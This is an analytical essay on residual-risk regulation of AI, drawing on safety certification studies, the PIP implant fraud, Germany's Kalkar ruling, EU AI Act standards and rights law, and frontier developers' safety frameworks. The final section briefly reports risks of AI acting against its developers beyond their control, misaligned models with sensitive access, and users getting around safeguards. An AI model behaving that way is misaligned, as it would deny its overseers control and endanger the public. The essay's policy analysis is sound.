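*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workers' health and safety. The study combined records from large certification companies with US government data on injuries. It found that workplaces that sought certification were already safer, and that certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20% relative to comparable workplaces.

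That is encouraging, but a matched comparison cannot rule out every other cause. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for certification and repair the machines, and the benefit of the repairs would then look like an effect of certification. These workplaces also chose to adopt the standard. A company that adopts one only because the law requires it may put in less effort, so 20% is probably too optimistic a forecast for a compulsory standard.

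Random selection avoids both kinds of bias. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection lowered the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study shows that preventive rules can reduce harm when an official visits and enforces them, but not that companies would do as well if they assessed themselves.

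### Evidence from medical devices and hiring software

There is less research on AI products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

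The high number of early recalls suggests that some faults were present when the products went on sale and that earlier checks missed them. Most such devices reach the US market because they are similar to an existing product, often without a clinical trial of the new one. The 6% figure does not measure how often devices fail or cause harm. A company may have noticed and corrected a problem before anyone was hurt, and some devices may have no recalls because nobody checked them for faults. The study also did not compare these devices with ones sold without authorisation, so it cannot show how much harm authorisation prevented.

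New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the closest existing test of a preventive duty for AI in hiring. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is being used. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the software.

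For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. An employer whose audit looks bad has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, and a researcher who studied only those audits could get too favourable a picture of hiring software.

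Enforcement did not correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Nobody can tell from these studies whether the required audits reduced discrimination, because so few employers visibly complied.

### The certified breast implants

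The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a valid European certificate while filling many of them with cheap, unapproved industrial silicone. About 300,000 women, possibly more, received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped sales in 2010. A British expert review led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

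TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system, the same kind of system that EN 18286 covers. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP hid the industrial silicone and showed them records for the approved kind. The auditors did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to do either unless they had evidence that a device might not comply.

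The PIP fraud shows a weakness in certifying a process, though one case can't establish how often certification fails. The auditors checked whether PIP had a system for making safe implants, and PIP produced convincing evidence of one. Laboratory tests of a few implants taken from a shop could have exposed the fraud. EU device law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

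The equivalent for the triage AI would be for an inspector to test the version a hospital uses, with patient records the supplier has never seen. That would catch a supplier who had tested one version and sold another, as well as an honest supplier whose system performs worse in practice than in the supplier's tests.

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, because those duties do not apply until December 2027. Researchers might then compare systems that follow the new standards with older, exempt ones, but the newer systems would probably be better even without the standards. Authorities could produce much stronger evidence by randomly choosing which providers to inspect first, as California did with workplaces, and comparing the harm reported for them and for providers not yet inspected.

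## Who decides what is acceptable, and the case of fundamental rights

The draft standard on AI risk management lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk. In 1978, Germany's constitutional court ruled on whether a legislature may leave such a decision to someone else. The case concerned a fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor designed to make more fuel than it consumes.

### The Kalkar decision

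In December 1972, German authorities issued the first permit to build a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", but it set no numerical limit on the remaining risk. An administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the constitutional court.

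The German Federal Constitutional Court, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the Act. Its reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. Parliament must itself make the essential decisions when the state regulates matters that affect basic rights. Whether to allow nuclear power is one of these decisions, and parliament made it by passing the Act.
2. Parliament may leave the kind and extent of acceptable risk to the executive, which is better equipped to keep adjusting precautions as knowledge changes. Rigid rules in a statute could make reactors less safe.
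3. The executive must keep the probability of an accident as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be worse.
4. If unexpected developments call the original decision into question, the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine it.

The court gave no formula for the third point. The simplest formula would keep the expected number of deaths the same, so an accident that could kill 10,000 people would have to be 1,000 times less likely than one that could kill ten. The court's phrase "as low as possible" is stricter than that.

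"Residual risk" had a narrower meaning in this case than it has in product safety. Huber's *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law* describes a scale. At the top is *danger*, where damage is likely enough for the authorities to step in. Below it is *risk*, where nobody knows enough to say whether there is a danger. At the bottom is *residual risk*, where damage seems practically impossible according to all experience. The court held that all citizens must bear residual risk as a burden of living in society. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge, and a state that insisted on absolute certainty could hardly approve any technology. The court called such risks "inescapable" (quoted in Kersten 2012, *A Farewell to Residual Risk*).

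The judgment therefore gives weak support for accepting AI's routine errors. The court said that the Act did not allow for residual *damage*, only for a probability of damage that nobody could rule out. Five avoidable deaths a year in the emergency department are damage that the hospital can predict. Patients may have good reason to accept these deaths, since fifteen people would die without the AI, but that reason comes from comparing the alternatives and not from Kalkar.

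Parliament re-examined its choice after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and voted by 513 to 79 to close every German nuclear plant by the end of 2022 (the last three ran until April 2023). According to Kersten, an ethics commission had found that the risks were the same as before, but that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had ended the belief that one could not happen in Germany. He finds it paradoxical that the law treated nuclear power as too risky to keep but acceptable for another decade. The Kalkar reactor never went into operation.

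### Three technical yardsticks

The court also compared three phrases that a legislature can use to tie a legal duty to technical knowledge. For the triage AI, they would lead to different duties about the uncommon stroke that no test patient had:

| Yardstick | What an authority has to establish | When the supplier must deal with the stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | Once most suppliers test for it |
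| State of the art | What advanced practice can do, even without general acceptance | Once somebody has a workable method |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | What the latest science considers necessary | Once research shows the danger |

The first standard is the easiest to apply, because an inspector only has to find out what most engineers do, but it lags behind new technology. The second reduces the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. The third is the strictest. The court held that the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and nobody can build it yet. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risk by design only as far as technically feasible, although the remaining risk must be acceptable.

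"State of the art" means different things in the two fields. For CEN-CENELEC, it means accepted good practice, which is close to the German court's lowest level. That level suits a mature technology such as lifts. But in AI, where good practice can change within months, a supplier could meet it with methods that researchers already know to be inadequate.

### From a public authority to the company

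EU legislators made the first decision themselves, as the German parliament did, when they chose which uses of AI to ban and which to allow under preventive duties. The next decision went to a different kind of body:

| | The Kalkar reactor | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who allows the technology | The German parliament | The European Parliament and the Council |
| Who judges the remaining risk | A licensing authority | The provider |
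| When an authority checks | Before construction | For most listed uses, after the sale, if at all |
| What people at risk can challenge in court | The licence | No licence exists |

A defender of the AI Act could reply that the German court accepted vague wording too. It did, but on the understanding that public authorities and courts would supply the missing detail. It also stressed that the executive has democratic legitimacy of its own. A supplier of triage systems has none, and it saves money by choosing a lenient limit. The argument from flexibility carries over to AI and the argument from legitimacy doesn't. (Kalkar is German constitutional law, so it does not bind the EU's legislators in any case.)

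Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, list the value judgements that somebody has to make under the Act, including what fairness or dignity means for a given system, how to combine different harms into one figure, and how much risk is acceptable. They want more political debate about these choices, which may otherwise lack democratic legitimacy. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, similarly describes the Act as a compromise that departed from a broader approach centred on whether society accepts AI.

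Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then all at Oxford, criticised the Act in two papers in 2024. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, they object that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Trustworthiness and acceptable risk are separate matters, since a patient may distrust a system whose risk an expert has approved. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* considers how standards bodies can handle a word like "fairness". They can define it themselves, although technical committees tend to exclude the public. They can also record any existing consensus and leave the hard questions to developers, which is roughly how the draft on risk management handles acceptable levels of risk.

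One proposal is that standards should require providers to test systems in specified ways and publish the results, so that people with more legitimacy can decide locally what risk is acceptable. The triage supplier would publish the system's miss rate for each language group, and the hospital would discuss with patients' representatives whether to accept it. This seems the most practical of the reforms, because it needs no agreement on a single limit, but hospitals would need the time and expertise to use the figures.

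An older legal objection rests on *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which the European Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could not delegate wide discretionary powers to private bodies. Supporters of standards answer that the EU delegates no power because nobody has to follow a standard. That is formally correct, but the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that, in practice, following the standard can be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance.

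### Who sits on the committee

The Ombudsman was responding to a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards. The group also objected that the committee does not publish its minutes or the names of its members' employers. The European Commission replied that, according to a survey in spring 2025, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee's experts.

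The survey's result is uncertain because, according to ETUC, only 146 of the 195 people eligible responded. If the other 49 all worked for industry, the share from outside it could be as low as 38%. Independent consultants may also have industry clients. Outsiders cannot easily check who the experts work for, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result.

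The people most exposed to a system's errors are less well represented on the committee. Consumers, trade unions, small companies and environmental groups each have an official, EU-funded representative. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works for children, also take part. But the budgets are small, and long procedures are expensive to attend. The EU gives ETUC, the trade union body, an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards. Emergency patients who speak little of the local language are unlikely to have a representative there who focuses mainly on them.

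Affected people might have a say later, when an organisation decides to use the system. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and certain insurers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use it. ETUC describes a guide by two organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Denmark's human rights institute, that recommends involving affected people or their representatives in that assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has no such duty under Article 27.

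### Expertise, speed and review

Expertise is a good reason to let engineers decide how to measure a miss rate, how many test cases a supplier needs and what its records should contain, but not to let them decide that a 3% miss rate is acceptable, because knowing how to measure a risk does not give them special authority over who should bear it.

The AI standards were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties those standards support. Speed is therefore not a reason to prefer committees to parliaments.

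The Commission's review is more substantial. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined every draft and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states and the Parliament can object to one after citation. If a standard falls short, the Commission can write its own *common specifications*, though it had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman.

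The Commission says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a draft standard that satisfies the law. Since Article 9 specifies no acceptable level of risk, a standard can satisfy it without specifying one. The Commission's checklist, under which requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, may cause more difficulty. Two suppliers that choose limits of 3% and 6% for the same product will find it hard to show that neither choice is arbitrary.

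The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration in how the Commission managed the process, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025), the case page her office opened the year before. It is for legislators to decide whether private committees should make what she had called "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights.

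### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling standards, so for decades people often had to buy the documents that determined how companies complied with the law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (case C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice overturned the refusal on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in access to them outweighs the commercial interest in selling them.

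The Commission must therefore disclose a cited standard on request. The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN and CENELEC to publish them free of charge. Its reasoning should cover EN 18286, the quality management standard the Commission has already cited. The Commission argues that the reasoning does not cover drafts such as prEN 18228, which have no legal effect until they are cited.

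The court also took no position on minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. A patients' group can now read a finished standard, but by then it is too late to influence the text, and the group cannot find out who argued for a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, which helps groups that know about it and have someone who can read 70 pages of technical requirements.

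### Why rights fit the risk formula badly

Deaths in an emergency department are easy to count, so it makes sense to multiply their probability by their severity. The AI Act defines risk the same way for harm to fundamental rights, where both probability and severity are hard to assess.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses AI to choose which of 10,000 job applicants to interview. The applicants include 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and the AI wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 140 of the women. The 40 extra wrongful rejections of women equal 0.4% of all applications, so a provider could call this disadvantage unlikely. Yet over a whole year, some woman will almost certainly lose an interview this way. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which event the probability refers to, so a provider can choose the version that suits it. A company that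 collects little data may observe no violations and put the probability at zero.

Discrimination also involves a comparison between people, so neither a single rejection letter nor a rejection total that combines men and women will reveal it. Interference with privacy often comes before any further damage, which may never follow. If an AI reads applicants' private messages without permission, it has interfered with their privacy even if nobody acts on what it finds. The probability of interference is then 100%, even though there may be no visible injury.

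Measuring severity requires a unit, and money is a poor one for many rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a third country. That award does not make it acceptable for a company to take people's data whenever it gains more than €400 from each of them.

Scoring effects on rights in points is not much better. MediaLaws (2025) published a worked matrix that scores the effects of an AI system on different rights. It gives human dignity an intensity of 10 and an effort of remediation of 2, which average to a severity of 6. With a likelihood of 1, the final score is also 6. The freedom to conduct a business receives the same scores. A reader who saw only the results would think that a threat to human dignity and a burden on a company were equivalent.

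Gasiola and colleagues think rights and measurement can still be compatible. They suggest ranking interferences by severity, without putting a price on them, and considering severity before probability. Parts of the Act already work this way. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because the intrusion is severe, however rarely it leads to a wrongful arrest. Ranking is a sensible compromise as long as nobody does arithmetic with the ranks, since an interference ranked fourth is not necessarily twice as bad as one ranked second.

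### The proportionality test

EU law has its own method for deciding when an interference with a right is permissible. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets conditions that a limit must meet. Suppose that a public employer wants an AI system to read applicants' social media posts before hiring them for sensitive jobs:

1. **Legal basis.** A law must provide for the limit. The employer's own policy is not enough.
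2. **Essence.** The limit must leave the core of the right intact. Unrestricted access to everything an applicant has ever written would probably fail here.
3. **Aim.** The limit must serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. Keeping violent people out of jobs with children would qualify.
4. **Suitability.** Reading the posts must actually help to identify such people.
5. **Necessity.** No less intrusive method may do the job as well. If a check of criminal records would, the employer must use that.
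6. **Balance.** The gain must justify the intrusion that is left.

The two closest pieces of official guidance follow the same logic. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), tells policymakers to assess first how important an objective is and how far a measure would achieve it, then how deeply the measure would interfere with privacy. In its *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), the European Commission asks its officials to look for less intrusive alternatives when they plan new laws.

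The order of the test makes it different from cost-benefit analysis, because a measure that fails on necessity is unlawful however large its benefits are. The test also requires reasons that a court can examine, whereas a risk score may provide only a number.

The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and national governments when they apply EU law. Private employers have similar duties under EU equality law. *Direct discrimination*, such as rejecting someone because she is a woman, is unlawful with few exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer may defend such a rule by proving that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

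### The draft standard's annex on rights

In Annex C of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC try to bring some of this reasoning into product safety. The annex covers who is legally obliged to respect fundamental rights, how protection varies in scope, strength and character, how to set acceptability criteria for *interferences* with rights, and then how to assess the extent of an interference. A lawyer would normally take scope to mean the situations that a right covers, and strength to mean how far the law allows limits on it.

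"Interference" is a better word than "harm" here, because it covers the applicant whose messages an AI has read but who has suffered nothing else. Treating rights separately according to their strength also avoids the mistake in the scoring matrix. But the annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still conform.

Other standards rely on the annex too. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft of the quality management standard, refers readers to prEN 18228 for the scope and strength of rights. The annex could still change, since the German and English edition of prEN 18228, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), was a draft in September.

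Whoever checks compliance will have little experience to draw on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports an analysis by the Commission's research centre, which found that the AI standards are the only EU product standards of this type to cover fundamental rights, and that this creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess conformity. An assessor can test whether a guard keeps fingers out of a machine, but judges normally decide whether a disadvantage to women is justified.

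### A hiring system with a remaining gap

The company with 10,000 applicants can choose between four methods:

| Method | Qualified men wrongly rejected | Qualified women wrongly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters without AI | 20% (200) | 26% (260) | 460 |
| First version of the AI | 10% (100) | 18% (180) | 280 |
| Retrained AI | 10% (100) | 14% (140) | 240 |
| Retrained AI that ignores career breaks | 12% (120) | 12.5% (125) | 245 |

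The first version makes far fewer mistakes than the recruiters, and women are less likely to suffer one. Yet the gap between men and women widens from six percentage points to eight. Interviews are limited, so a woman's chances depend partly on how well the system treats the men she competes with. The change would still pass a test that measured only total harm.

Retraining reduces the gap to four points. Suppose the provider then finds that the gap arises because the AI marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men have taken to look after children. If the provider minimises total errors, it will keep the retrained AI, which makes five fewer mistakes than the version that ignores career breaks.

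Under equality law, the employer would have to justify the rule about career breaks. Finding capable staff is a legitimate aim, and the rule helps slightly. But without the rule, the employer would wrongly reject 15 fewer qualified women and 20 more qualified men, which would nearly close the gap. The employer would have to persuade a court that five fewer mistakes among 2,000 qualified people justify a clear disadvantage to women. It would probably fail, so a gap that looks acceptable when measured by expected harm may well be unlawful.

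The company could also close the gap by setting a stricter cut-off for men, until it rejected 14% of qualified applicants of both sexes. That would be direct discrimination, because it would treat men worse on the basis of their sex, and it would not reduce the error rate for women. Equal error rates are therefore not always lawful or desirable, a problem separate from the mathematical conflict between measures of fairness.

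Once the AI ignores career breaks, a gap of half a percentage point remains between qualified men and women. With 1,000 qualified people of each sex, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three points in either direction, so nobody can tell whether this one is real. The provider would need about 67,000 qualified people of each sex to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of half a point. The measured gap also depends on who judged which applicants were qualified. If managers who underrated women made those judgments, the true gap could be larger. CEN-CENELEC's separate draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers distorted data of this kind as well as bias from a system's design.

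### Whether a violation can be an acceptable risk

One position is that no violation of a right can be an acceptable residual risk. Rights exist partly to stop a majority from benefiting from harm to a few people. If a provider could accept some discriminatory rejections because the system helps everyone else, equal treatment would be one more item in a cost-benefit analysis. A company also has no authority to waive other people's rights.

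This is persuasive for deliberate violations and for rights that allow no limits. A provider could not justify selling a system designed to reject women by showing that it rarely did so. But people disagree about which rights are absolute. Interreg Greece-Bulgaria's *Annex 11 Charter of fundamental rights* (2025), a checklist for an EU funding programme, lists as absolute the right to life, human dignity and the rule against trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, although the Court of Justice had accepted a limit on that rule in 2014.

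The position wrongly treats a *risk* of violation as a violation. Human recruiters discriminate too, so an employer that had to rule out every violation could not hire anybody, with or without AI. Even though Kalkar involved the right to life, the court demanded stricter protection against worse harms rather than certainty that nobody would die.

The opposite position is that the law already permits justified limits on most rights, so residual risk to rights is nothing new. This is true of privacy, data protection and indirect discrimination. But a limit needs a purpose to be justified, and errors usually have none. If a fault makes an employer's AI reject everyone from one district, the rejections serve no aim that a court could weigh. The employer may still be able to justify using a system that sometimes makes mistakes, once it has taken every necessary and proportionate step to prevent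 them. The Charter also requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, and a provider's risk file cannot replace that law.

The defensible view, narrower than either of these, is that a provider may accept some probability of a violation if no reasonable alternative would lower it further and the right allows such a judgement. Any violation that occurs is still unlawful, so the rejected woman keeps her claim against the employer, whatever the provider judged acceptable.

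She may have trouble using it. Under EU equality law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. But in *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant is not entitled to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, or on what criteria. A complete refusal to disclose information may still count against the employer. Without the error rates for men and women, she might never learn that they differed.

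## Catastrophic risk from the most capable models

*Frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or they might act against their developers' wishes in a way the developers cannot stop. When an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can sue, and the provider can study such rejections and correct the system. After a catastrophe, there may be few people left to compensate and no chance to correct anything. Companies and regulators now describe these dangers in terms of residual risk, though the concept fits them less well than it fits the risks in an emergency department.

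### Why the usual method strains

An estimate of residual risk normally starts from how often something has gone wrong. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, but the record is short, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. By the counting rule for certification tests, four years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 53%. This calculation also assumes the same risk every year, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. More testing doesn't make up for the short record, because estimating the rate of very rare failures takes too many tests.

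The usual method also relies on learning from mistakes. If a triage system misses an unusual kind of stroke, its developers repair it after the first deaths, which protects later patients. A catastrophe that killed much of humanity would leave few people for a repair to protect. A company also cannot recall a model once somebody has stolen or published its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can make more.

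Most of the people at risk have no say in the decision. The emergency patients did not choose the AI either, but most of them are safer with it. Hansson would let one person expose another to risk only within a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. A farmer who has never used a chatbot might die in the same catastrophe as the developer's shareholders, but gets a much smaller share of the gains.

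### Small probabilities of very large harm

If 200 hospitals use the triage AI with a nurse's check, about 1,000 of their patients die avoidably each year. A frontier model with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people would have the same expected annual toll. Officials can count the hospital deaths, but the model will almost certainly cause no such catastrophe during its few years of use. Its record would probably look just as good if the true probability were one in a thousand.

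If the same model also caused 100 ordinary deaths a year, the possible catastrophe would still account for 91% of its expected deaths. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a twentieth would prevent as many expected deaths as halving the ordinary ones.

The general tests of acceptability then depend almost entirely on a figure that nobody can measure. With £2 million for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require a company to pay up to the following amounts to remove the risk:

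| Yearly probability of a billion deaths | Expected deaths a year | Most the company would have to spend a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | £2 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | £20 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | £2 trillion |

The central estimate matters less than the chance that it is badly wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about scientific arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Any such argument may contain a mistake, so the probability of the disaster is

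*P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)*

Suppose a company estimates the yearly probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its analysis is flawed, in which case the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the company's estimate. Halving the company's estimate would lower the overall probability by less than half a percent, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it by nearly half. The company therefore gains more from having outsiders look for flaws in its analysis than from refining its estimate.

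This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough harm can make it outweigh everything else, however far-fetched it is. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, so a small chance that AI prevents a terrible pandemic would count as a very large benefit. A sensible safeguard is to ask for a plausible route to the harm, with some evidence for each step.

### The EU's Code of Practice

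The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, these providers have had to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole of society.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to fulfil them. The chapter on safety and security asks a company to do roughly the following:

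1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Define *risk tiers* for each of these, in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. Test the model and estimate its risks.
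4. Add a *safety margin*, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, add safeguards, and assess it again.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of the tasks in a test of laboratory skills, but the company's past tests have underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points. To leave a margin for that error, the company should add the safeguards when a model completes 35% of the tasks.

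The fifth step has the same gap as the draft standard on AI risk management. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but must set the criteria in advance so that they cannot relax them just before a release. This constrains a company that is about to launch a model, but it is a weaker constraint over a longer period because the company can revise its framework between launches. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in May. The changes may well have been improvements, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare one model with the next.

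The Code differs from a harmonised standard in who wrote it and in its legal effect. In *AI Act Documents*, its chairs describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission and call the Code a voluntary tool. A company may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

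The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public authority can therefore overrule a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, though usually only after the model is released.

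### What the companies promise

Most frontier developers have their own safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts twelve companies with one, starting with Anthropic in 2023. The frameworks rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability is easier to test than a probability of disaster, but it is only part of the risk. The danger from a model that could help a novice make a weapon also depends on how easily people can get past its safeguards.

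The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one concerns AI that greatly speeds up research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the "remaining absolute risk" for each of these dangers and explains whether the benefits justify it.

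Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations:

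- If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

When a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This is probably when a firm promise would benefit the public most, and also when keeping it would hurt the company most.

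Anthropic has a point about the limits of what one company can achieve, but every company can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each add a yearly catastrophic risk of one in 10,000, for a total of one in 2,000. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave four-fifths of the risk in place, and if all five reason this way, none will stop. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers and requires its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report in which this kind of argument plays a major role. GovAI concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but that the benefit depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

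OpenAI makes a firmer promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no settled tiers for manipulation.

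OpenAI does not define "acceptable". Its figure of 50 deaths describes the size of an accident but sets no limit on its probability. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites combines the same 50 deaths with a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is older but still in use, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. A model with Critical capability needs these safeguards even during development.

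In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises to review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its *critical capability levels*. The safety case must show that the risk is manageable. The company also extended the review to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
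| What calls for stronger safeguards | Capability thresholds | Risk tiers and capability thresholds | Critical capability levels |
| Test for the remaining risk | Whether the benefits justify it | Whether it is "acceptable" | Whether it is manageable |
| Numerical limit on that risk | None | None | None |
| Promise to hold a model back | In stated competitive situations | If the risk is above the acceptable level | If the safety case is inadequate |

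A model can cross a risk threshold and still be released. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released the model that month.

### What the risk reports leave in place

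Anthropic publishes the most detailed account of residual risk. Earlier in 2026, in a report on its model Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release.

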